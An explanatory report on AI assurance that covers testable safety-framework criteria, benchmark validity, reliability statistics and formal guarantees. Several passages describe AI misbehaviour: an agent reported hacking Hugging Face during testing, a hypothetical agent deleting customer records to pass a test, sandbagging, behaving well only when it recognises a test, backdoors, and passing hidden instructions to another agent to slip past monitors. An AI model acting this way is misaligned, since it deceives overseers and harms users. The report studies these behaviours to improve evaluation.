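# Assurance methods for AI safety: turning risk frameworks into testable, preregistered criteria

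## What it takes to make a safety framework testable

AI assurance means producing and checking evidence about whether an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. It usually starts from a safety framework, a document in which a developer or researcher states which AI risks they will manage, at what thresholds and by what measures. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a document, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and NVIDIA.

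California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. Nobody can establish whether a developer followed its framework unless it has criteria that specify what an evaluator will measure, how, and which result counts as success or failure.

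### What the frameworks contain

Most frameworks have an if-then structure. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer applies certain protections or stops. A threshold is a value or a described capability that triggers a decision or a safeguard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July 8, lists four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems (those with goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. For each threshold, it gives the protections Anthropic plans for itself and more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. These recommendations are mostly that a developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly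 more likely.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three Tracked Categories, including biology and chemistry, which are areas of capability that could create new risks of severe harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A critic replied in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, or how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming.

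Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated to version 3.1 on April 17, uses Critical Capability Levels to mark the threats that call for the strictest governance and mitigation. The new version adds Tracked Capability Levels below these, which trigger a proportionate assessment when a risk is significant but not yet critical, according to the newsletter commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. xAI's framework (2026), effective June 30, names four domains of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cybersecurity; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. xAI commits to proceeding with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

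### Why "no serious uplift" cannot fail a test

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. Suppose a developer promises that its model gives "no serious uplift" to would-be makers of biological weapons. A trial then finds that novices with the model complete 40 percent of a laboratory protocol, while novices with a search engine complete 30 percent. The developer can call the ten-point difference minor, and a critic can call it serious. The promise can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't specify the users, the comparison, the task, the size of effect that counts as serious, or a rule for handling uncertainty.

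Anthropic's wording supplies some of this. Its threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, but still depends on the phrase "significantly help". The threshold for novel weapons is more specific. It describes a team with millions of dollars that could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. It suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

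Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to being numerical. One way to reach it is for AI progress to run at twice the rate it otherwise would have, so that one year brings what two years brought before. If a normal year multiplies "effective" computing power by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81. Someone must also judge whether automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the speed-up. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

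A falsifiable version of the uplift promise might be that, among people with a science degree and no laboratory training, the share who complete a named, harmless stand-in protocol within eight weeks is at most ten percentage points higher with the model than with internet search. The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference would have to be within the ten-point limit. Critics can dispute any of these numbers before the trial starts.

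### From hazard to decision

Getting from a framework to a verdict takes eight steps, each of which requires judgment: hazard, threat model, claim, measurable quantity, threshold, decision rule, evidence and decision.

A hazard is a possible source of harm, and somebody has to choose which hazards to list. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, argue that the list has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and they observe that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

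A threat model traces the path from hazard to harm, including who acts, how the system helps them, and what obstacles they must overcome. Nuclear engineers do this with fault trees, which break an accident such as core damage into smaller failures and attach a probability to each. The method transfers badly to AI because, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains, engineers must be able to specify in advance how a system will fail, and they cannot do this for general-purpose systems in open-ended environments. The European Union's Code of Practice for such systems calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the phrase. Modellers therefore rely heavily on expert opinion to decide which paths are plausible.

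The claim is a statement about the system that, if true, would block the path. Deciding whether it blocks the whole path or only one branch takes judgement. An evaluator then picks a quantity to measure. The concern at this step is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Setting the threshold is partly an ethical matter, because someone has to decide how much risk other people should bear.

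A decision rule, stated in advance, turns a test result into pass, fail or inconclusive. Writing one means deciding which error to risk more, because a rule that rarely passes a dangerous system will often hold up a safe one. Testers also have to decide how many runs to do, which tools to use, and how long to keep trying when the model fails a task.

The next step is the decision, which may not follow from the rule. OpenAI drew on internal evaluations and expert assessments together to conclude that it could not rule out critical capabilities in its model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). xAI leaves room for "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

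Relying on an overall judgement is defensible because tests have bugs, and a rule applied without thought would force a developer to trust a result it had good reason to disbelieve. But a judgement made after the results are known can excuse any result. Preregistration means recording hypotheses, methods and decision rules, with a verifiable date, before anyone knows the results. It still allows judgement, but lets outsiders see when that judgement changes.

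### An agent that stays within its scope

An AI agent carries out tasks by using tools, for example to run commands, edit files or send requests. A developer of agents might want to claim that "given a task and a stated scope, the agent takes no action outside that scope". Actions outside the scope are a real hazard. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

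To test the claim, an evaluator must first define an action. Here it means any tool call that reads, changes, runs or sends something, whether or not the call succeeds. If only successful calls counted, an agent that was blocked from leaving its scope could look the same as one that never tried. The scope is the set of actions permitted by the person who gave the task. The population of tasks is the collection from which the evaluator draws the test, such as maintenance jobs in a company's own software. It must include tasks on which leaving the scope would help, because an agent that meets no obstacles has little reason to go outside its scope.

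The last thing to specify is the tolerated rate, which the claim as worded sets at zero. No number of clean runs can prove such a claim, although one stray action would refute it, so a testable version needs a rate above zero and a unit, such as per action or per task. For an agent that takes 200 actions per task and strays independently, a rate of once in 10,000 actions is the same as straying in about 2 percent of tasks.

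Here is the claim carried through all the steps, with invented numbers:

| Step | The claim about scope |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An agent with passwords and network access damages systems that nobody asked it to touch |
| Threat model | Blocked on an ordinary job, the agent finds a password that works elsewhere and uses it |
| Claim | Given a task and a stated scope, the agent takes no action outside that scope |
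| Measurable quantity | Share of task runs with at least one out-of-scope action, attempted or completed |
| Threshold | 1 run in 1,000 |
| Decision rule | In 3,000 runs: pass at 0 violations, fail at 7 or more, otherwise inconclusive |
| Evidence | Complete logs of tool calls, with two reviewers for each doubtful one |
| Decision | Release, release without network access, or hold back |

Under the decision rule, either verdict is unlikely to be a fluke. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no violations in 3,000 runs would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or just under 5 percent. The chance of seeing seven or more would be about 3 percent. However, an agent with half the tolerated rate would pass only about 22 percent of the time, and nearly all its other results would be inconclusive.

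Changing the definition of scope can reverse the verdict. Suppose an agent is asked to repair a failing test in a payments program, and its instructions permit it to edit files in the payments folder and run the test suite. Under a literal definition, any other action is out of scope, while under an intent-based definition, an action is out of scope if the person who assigned the job would object to it.

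An agent might write a temporary file outside the folder in 40 of its 3,000 runs and clean up each time. It would fail under the literal definition but pass under the other, because no owner would mind. A second agent might never leave the folder but, in 30 runs, delete customer records stored there because the deletion makes the failing test pass. It would pass under the literal definition but fail under the other.

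Both definitions are defensible. A program can apply the literal one to the logs, so two evaluators will get the same count. OpenAI's guidance favours the one based on intent. According to CNA, its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave) has been based on faithfulness to human intent rather than literal obedience since October 29, 2026. But intent is harder to score and varies between people. Zvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the same revision made control of side effects a principle users can override, so an identical stray file might be a violation for one user and not for another. A careful developer would report both counts, each with its own rule. If the developer chose the definition after reading the logs, either agent could be made to pass.

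### What a low score takes for granted

Even with settled definitions, concluding that a model is safe because it scores low on the dangerous behaviour requires further assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers list and defend these assumptions. In the usual procedure they describe, evaluators consider how a system could cause harm, design proxies for the dangerous tasks, try to get the model to perform them, and restrict the model if it succeeds. If it fails, developers treat it as unlikely to be dangerous.

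The inference fails if the threat model is incomplete, because a low score on the routes evaluators tested is not evidence about a route they missed. For example, evaluators who test the scope claim by watching only commands and network requests would miss an agent that leaves instructions for a second agent in a file it is allowed to edit. Barnett and Thiergart think a claim of complete coverage may be justifiable for misuse, where evaluators need to find only the routes that malicious people could find, though matching a hostile state would be hard. They are much more doubtful about AI systems acting on their own, which may notice routes that no human would.

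Using a proxy task to rule out a dangerous capability relies on an easily overlooked assumption that any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy. If that is true, a model that cannot do the proxy cannot do the dangerous task. But the assumption is false if there is another way to do the dangerous task. For example, a model that cannot write a new exploit may still get into a network with a password that somebody left in a public file.

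Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance. A low score may reflect poor prompting, missing tools or strategic underperformance by the model. When testing for misuse, evaluators can give themselves an advantage over the public, for instance by testing versions without safety training while ordinary users get monitored access. They have no such advantage when testing for autonomous behaviour, so they would have to get close to the true limit of what the model can do. The scope claim raises a different problem because it concerns what an agent does rather than what it can do. An agent with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when it is being tested, might stay within its scope only during the test.

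Barnett and Thiergart identify seven further assumptions that forecasts about future models require. The most open to challenge is that warning signs will appear well before dangerous capabilities do, with a large enough gap in computing power for evaluators to step in. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method that predicts how large this gap will be, or even whether it will exist.

Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review the assumptions, and they want development of high-risk systems to stop unless the assumptions very probably hold. They also maintain that several of the assumptions cannot be justified today, so the rule could amount to a ban. They accept that, and still want developers to run the evaluations for the information they give. Disclosing the assumptions is the easier part to adopt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes "Threat modeling is sufficient"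 as a numbered claim with its own argument, so outsiders can at least contest it. The report also lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more prevalent than the company believes.

### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, published an assessment of twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. They gave each framework a percentage score on every criterion, with supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

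Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A developer that adopted the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54 percent.

Developers' frameworks score poorly on the parts that a test most depends on. Stelling and colleagues expect a framework to state a risk tolerance, which is the greatest probability and severity of harm that the developer will accept. The developer should then translate the tolerance into pairs of indicators, each consisting of a measurable sign of risk and a measurable standard that safeguards must meet once that sign appears. All twelve developers scored below 25 percent on defining a tolerance, and their thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A framework that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 39 percent on risk analysis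 and evaluation, compared with 75 percent on governance.

The assessment covers what developers wrote, which may differ from what they do, and it scores whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. The scoring also involves subjective judgement, as its authors acknowledge, and it predates the 2026 versions of the frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A low score suggests that outsiders could not tell from the document whether a company's models are dangerous, but it is only weak evidence that they are.

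### xAI's numbers

xAI is the most instructive case of a developer that put numbers into its framework, because it later took them out. In a draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) listed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical laboratory skills, with a placeholder threshold of "X% (e.g. 15%)" beside the 22.1 percent that expert virologists scored on average. A reader could see the reasoning: keep the model below the experts.

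By the December 30, 2025 version of its framework, xAI (2025) named that test and three other public benchmarks for dangerous knowledge and skills but set no threshold for any of them. It did set thresholds for two other tests. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of an internal set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. Its dishonesty rate had to stay below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

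A model can fail either criterion, which makes both better than "no serious uplift", but they may not measure the right thing. A model that lied in 49 percent of the pressured cases would have met the honesty standard. The same threshold had already appeared in an earlier version of the framework, and a critic on LessWrong objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. The objection seems right about what can be inferred from MASK, since honesty in short exchanges is weak evidence of what a capable agent does with network access. The limit of 1 in 20 is harder to dismiss, but it is an average over questions, and persistent users try more than once. If each rephrasing had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, fourteen attempts would give better than even odds of getting one.

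The framework in force since June 30, 2026 contains neither number and names no benchmark. xAI now writes that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks", and it refers to risk tiers and safety margins without giving values for them. The new text does add harmful manipulation as a risk domain and a more detailed procedure for analysing risks. But critics can no longer run MASK to test whether a Grok model meets xAI's own standard, as they could under the previous framework.

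Evidence for or against a criterion comes in five main kinds. Benchmarks score a system on a fixed set of tasks, proofs show whether a described system has a formally specified property, and incident databases collect reported cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Design comparisons test whether one way of building a system makes a failure less likely than another. Safety cases are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

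## The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are attractive as safety evidence mainly because outsiders can repeat the test and use their results to dispute the developer's claims. While xAI's framework still set a limit on scores for the MASK benchmark, critics could do this without xAI's permission or internal records.

Once built, a test is also cheap to repeat, since the main expenses are computing time and scoring. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 81 percent used exact matching to score at least some answers, which a short program can do. A human trial of biological uplift takes weeks, and researchers have to start afresh for every new model.

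A benchmark keeps the tasks and scoring the same, so people can compare rival models or successive models from one developer. AIR 2024, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, takes its categories from eight government regulations and sixteen corporate policies. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its results for twenty models. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 85 percent of the requests and DBRX Instruct 25 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 refused 72 percent, and its GPT-4o of May 2024 refused 53 percent. These results would count against a claim that the newer OpenAI model was more cautious. They don't establish that it was more dangerous, because a refusal rate is only a proxy for harm prevented.

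### Construct validity

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues apply it to benchmarks by asking how well a score supports a claim about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. They divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, and also examine the claims its makers base on the results. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly.

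Suppose an evaluator builds a benchmark to test whether an agent stays within its scope. If every task is a coding job in a sealed folder, the benchmark has poor content validity, because it leaves out passwords, network requests and other agents. The score may also reflect coding ability rather than restraint, since a skilled agent might finish each job before it meets an obstacle. Yu and colleagues warn that scores on safety benchmarks may mostly reflect general capability. The evaluator can check for this by testing discriminant validity, which requires that the score not simply rise and fall with scores on unrelated abilities. The evaluator can also test convergent validity, which is agreement with other tests of the same phenomenon.

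Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, and 29 expert reviewers coded the 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark. Of the benchmarks, 78 percent came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as is typical for a concept like "harmlessness". About half of the papers (53.4 percent) offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

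Many benchmark makers also took tasks from convenient sources. For example, the AIME is a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Scores on a benchmark that borrows these questions don't predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle.

In their review, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, although they think leaked questions have probably helped to raise scores over time. They fault its makers for not analysing the errors that models make, and they want more clarity when people treat a score as evidence of "logical reasoning". A safety benchmark can likewise be sound evidence for a narrow claim without supporting a broader one made in a press release.

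The review has limits. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample excludes tests that AI companies release without peer review, many of which developers rely on. A paper without an argument for validity may still describe a valid benchmark, but anyone who wants to use that benchmark as safety evidence has to supply the argument.

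### What safety benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, defining safety broadly enough to include bias, privacy and resistance to attack. They sorted the benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk each one tests for and whether they understand it.

| Category | Meaning | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented failures that evaluators already monitor | 170 | A fixed list of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards |
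| Known unknowns | Failures people expect without knowing their exact form | 33 | A program that searches for new jailbreaks |
| Unknown knowns | Failures that researchers elsewhere understand but safety testers overlook | 5 | Poor performance on data unlike the training data |
| Unknown unknowns | Failures that nobody foresaw | 2 | Herding among agents that interact with one another |

The imbalance is less serious than it looks. A criterion has to specify a failure in advance, so nobody can write one for a failure that nobody has imagined. Open-ended searches are valuable because they find new failures, which evaluators can then put into fixed tests. A high score becomes misleading when a developer presents it as general evidence of safety. Benchmark makers do little to prevent this, since only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with an explicit statement of the risks they leave out.

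Safety engineers describe a risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. In 166 of the 210 benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and the makers of just 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. Yu and colleagues conclude that, across the whole sample, the benchmarks measure neither likelihood nor severity well enough to guide a decision about risk.

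They are right to treat their counts as indicative, because they added benchmarks only until new ones stopped revealing new patterns. That is a sensible way to discover kinds of flaw but a poor way to estimate how common each one is. Still, small coding errors would not change a result as lopsided as 166 out of 210.

### What a clean test shows

Even a valid benchmark supports only as strong a conclusion as its size allows. The arithmetic behind the 3,000-run rule for the scope claim works for any failure rate. If an agent goes outside its scope in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To reject a failure rate of 1 percent or more at 95 percent confidence, the evaluator needs enough runs that an agent with a rate of exactly 1 percent would pass them all no more than 5 percent of the time:

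0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The evaluator therefore needs 299 clean runs. An agent that strays in more than 1 percent of runs would be even less likely to produce them, so the test rejects those higher rates too. The 95 percent means that an agent that strays in 1 percent of runs or more would fail the test at least 95 percent of the time. It is not the probability that this particular agent strays in under 1 percent of runs, which also depends on how likely a bad agent was before the test.

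An evaluator who expects an occasional failure can plan a test that allows one. A test of 473 runs with at most one failure rejects a 1 percent failure rate at the same confidence as a test of 299 runs with none. But the evaluator has to choose that design beforehand, because extending a 299-run test to 473 after a failure at run 200 gives an agent that fails too often a second chance to pass.

The number of clean runs needed to show a small failure rate is about 3 divided by that rate, which soon becomes impractical as the rate falls. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an industrial safety standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Showing this with clean runs alone would take about 300,000 runs. The paper also cites an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would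 take about three billion clean hours to show. A benchmark can detect an agent that misbehaves once in a hundred tasks, but very rare disasters require other kinds of evidence.

The calculation also depends on test items being independent, which they often aren't. Rabanser and colleagues ran agents five times on each of 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. If an agent had no violations in all 130 runs and the runs were independent, an evaluator could reject violation rates above 2.3 percent. If the agent always did the same thing on the same task, the four repeats would add no information, so the evaluator would have only 26 observations and could reject only rates above 10.9 percent. Writing a hundred items from one template creates the same problem, because an agent that handles one of them will probably handle the rest.

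How much repetition helps depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely because the evaluator must account for how results would vary with a different set of questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, gives results for 22 models on three benchmarks. For some pairs of models, the difference may be statistically significant in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a leaderboard that ranks them correctly on the benchmark may be wrong about their order on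 other similar questions.

NIST recommends a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation across repeated attempts at the same question. A set of models averaged about 83 percent on two tasks, but the sources of variation differed. On word problems about tables of data, results varied relatively little across attempts at the same question but a lot between questions. On problems about logical fallacies, results varied more across attempts and less between questions. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore lean towards new questions for the first task and repeat runs for the second. The method gives narrower error ranges than simple averages but rests on more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check. Its results apply only to similar questions, so they don't show whether performance will hold in deployment (external validity).

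### What average accuracy hides

Two agents can each succeed in 70 percent of runs but differ in how predictably they fail. One might always complete the same 70 percent of tasks and always fail the rest, so an operator can avoid giving it the tasks it fails. Another might have a 70 percent chance of success on every task, so the operator can't know in advance which ones it will fail.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University built twelve metrics to measure differences of this kind. For consistency of outcomes, they take the success rate *s* on each task, compute (2*s* − 1)², and average over tasks. A task that the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, and a task it completes half the time scores 0. The first agent above gets 1 and the second gets 0.16, although their accuracy is identical. Other metrics cover robustness (whether the agent copes with broken tools, reformatted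 data and reworded instructions), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its success) and safety.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026), a letter on NIST's draft guidance for benchmark evaluations, describes a study of 14 models with over 500 benchmark runs. The later conference version covers 15 models released over 24 months and acknowledges a mistake in an earlier calculation of consistency. Accuracy rose over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that involve web browsing and file handling. Most models coped with tool failures, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt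 a task.

The results for safety were better. Recent models broke the rules of τ-bench much less often than earlier ones, and the most capable models from each company complied best. Safety is the property closest to the claim about scope, and here capability and reliability improved together, which complicates the study's main finding.

Using the compliance score as evidence for that claim would still be a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues count a task as compliant if the agent breaks none of the stated constraints. On τ-bench, the constraints forbid unauthorised changes, but they also require the agent to check identities, charge or refund the correct amounts, and resist customers who try to get around the policy. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is a permitted action done incorrectly. An agent could therefore score poorly because of arithmetic errors without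 ever leaving its scope. The evaluator would need to count unauthorised changes separately.

A single safety score can also obscure how severe the violations are. The study multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracts the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1, so an agent with minor violations in 4 percent of tasks and an agent with grave ones in 1 percent both score 0.99. Most people would rather use the first. Rabanser and colleagues recognise that averages hide rare disasters, so they keep safety out of their overall reliability score and report the frequency and severity of violations separately. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes most failures in agents generally as benign and a few as catastrophic.

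Two benchmarks are weak evidence about agents in general. The team also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and a language model judged the violations. The newest models tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and their successors may differ. The case for repeated runs doesn't depend on these results, since one run per task isn't enough to tell the two 70 percent agents apart.

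### From a score to a risk estimate

Estimating risk from a benchmark failure rate requires knowing how often the relevant situation arises and how much harm a failure does. Yu and colleagues define expected harm as the benchmark failure rate times prevalence times severity. On AIR 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet refused similar shares of requests for sexual content (83 percent) and requests involving violence or extremism (85 percent), but logs of real conversations contain far more sexual requests. After weighting for prevalence, they estimate that the model would comply with about eight times as many harmful sexual requests as violent ones.

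Modellers can estimate prevalence from logs, but rarely severity. For severity, they turn to expert elicitation, in which specialists express their judgement as numbers. In a trial benchmark on conversations with American teenagers about mental health, Yu and colleagues used expert elicitation to assign weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 to the four levels of a clinical scale of need for action. They multiplied these weights by how far each model's responses fell short of good practice, then by estimates of how many teenagers use each product and how common each problem is.

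GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good response in 12.5 percent of conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as great for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the calculation puts reach at 59 percent for OpenAI's product and 3 percent for Anthropic's. Since reach differs by a factor of about 20, these estimates imply slightly less harm per conversation for GPT-5.6 Sol. A parent choosing a chatbot and a regulator deciding where to look first should therefore draw different conclusions from the same benchmark.

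The factor of 14 is fragile. Yu and colleagues assumed how often teenagers have such conversations each month and used survey estimates of each product's reach. A language model graded the responses and agreed exactly with an expert on 77 percent of 30 sampled items. The factor also depends on the severity weights. If the experts had chosen 0.6 instead of 0.4 for the third level, every case at that level would have counted 50 percent more. Yu and colleagues offer the result as a guide to priorities and say that it does not estimate how many people come to harm.

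Yu and colleagues' separate estimate of copyright liability better shows how large the uncertainty can be. For a platform with 1,000 daily users, they combine a benchmark failure rate of 0.6 percent with the frequency of jailbreak attempts, the chance of a lawsuit and typical court awards. The result is around $10,000 a year. If the typical award of about $32,000 is replaced with a very low one ($345), the estimate falls to roughly $150. With a very high one ($2.9 million), it rises to more than $1 million. They also had no figure for the share of jailbreak attempts that concern copyright, so they used the rate for all jailbreaks. A developer can't use an estimate this loose to decide whether a system meets a limit of, for example, $50,000 a year, but can use it to identify which missing number to find.

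### Leaked, saturated and faulty tests

Benchmarks also become less useful over time or turn out to have been flawed from the start. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, had both problems. It gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. In 2024, OpenAI had experts screen 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500.

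OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, describes an audit of 138 of these problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4 percent of the problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests, for example, required details that the bug report never mentioned.

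The 59.4 percent figure overstates the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, and faulty tests are one reason models fail. The minimum is 16 percent, which is the share that the 82 or so faulty problems would make up if the other 362 had no flaws. Flaws at that rate are enough to ruin comparisons among models that already solve most of the sound problems, and they remained even though three experts had reviewed each problem.

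OpenAI also found contamination, which occurs when test material gets into a model's training data. The frontier models it tested could reproduce the original human fix for some problems. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so nobody can correct an old score without knowing the size of both effects. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30 percent of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

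Faulty items can distort a safety measure more than they distort accuracy. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. When they compared the two sets, almost every agent had better predictability on the clean set. A wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and correct look overconfident.

A benchmark is saturated when most systems score near the maximum. In the Princeton study, most models already scored near the maximum for coping with broken tools, so that metric could no longer distinguish between them. If every model passes all 300 items on a safety benchmark, developers may report that the problem is solved, but the result rules out only failure rates above about 1 percent. The remedy is to use harder items or more of them, chosen so that some current system fails them.

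To address contamination, Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items secret, generating new ones by program, and adding a canary string, a unique marker that helps people detect whether the test has entered a training set. NIST's AI evaluation programme, announced in July 2026, goes further by testing models on data that developers never see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported. Sealing the data protects scores from contamination but removes some of what made benchmarks attractive, because outsiders can't rerun the test or find its mistakes. Engineers identified the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading the tests, so whoever runs a sealed benchmark needs to let independent reviewers read its tests too.

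## The case for formally specified properties

Ruling out very rare failures by testing takes an impractical number of failure-free runs, and those runs cover only the kinds of task that somebody thought to include. A proof can avoid both limits. A formal property is a requirement written precisely enough that a proof can show whether a system, as described, meets it. For example, a program meant to return the larger of two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs. That is too many to test, but a short proof can show that the program is correct for all of them.

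*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to offer quantitative guarantees, and that tests alone can't supply them. Users found ways round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Someone can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A system that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. A proof that holds for every input covers hidden triggers and untested situations, even if nobody knows what they are.

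Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison makes their proposal look a little stronger than it is, because AI developers have no theory of large neural networks comparable to the physics of loads and materials that bridge engineers could use.

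Proofs also reduce the need to trust whoever supplies them. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it. A regulator could accept a proof from a company or AI system it doesn't trust.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues build a guarantee from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The world model is needed because harm usually depends on outcomes, such as somebody losing their data. Without it, a proof can only relate inputs to outputs, for example by showing that the program never sends a particular command.

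They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Bottom of the scale | In between | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: a model proved to be a sound simplification of physical law; 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
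| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 2: rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets; 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests; 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

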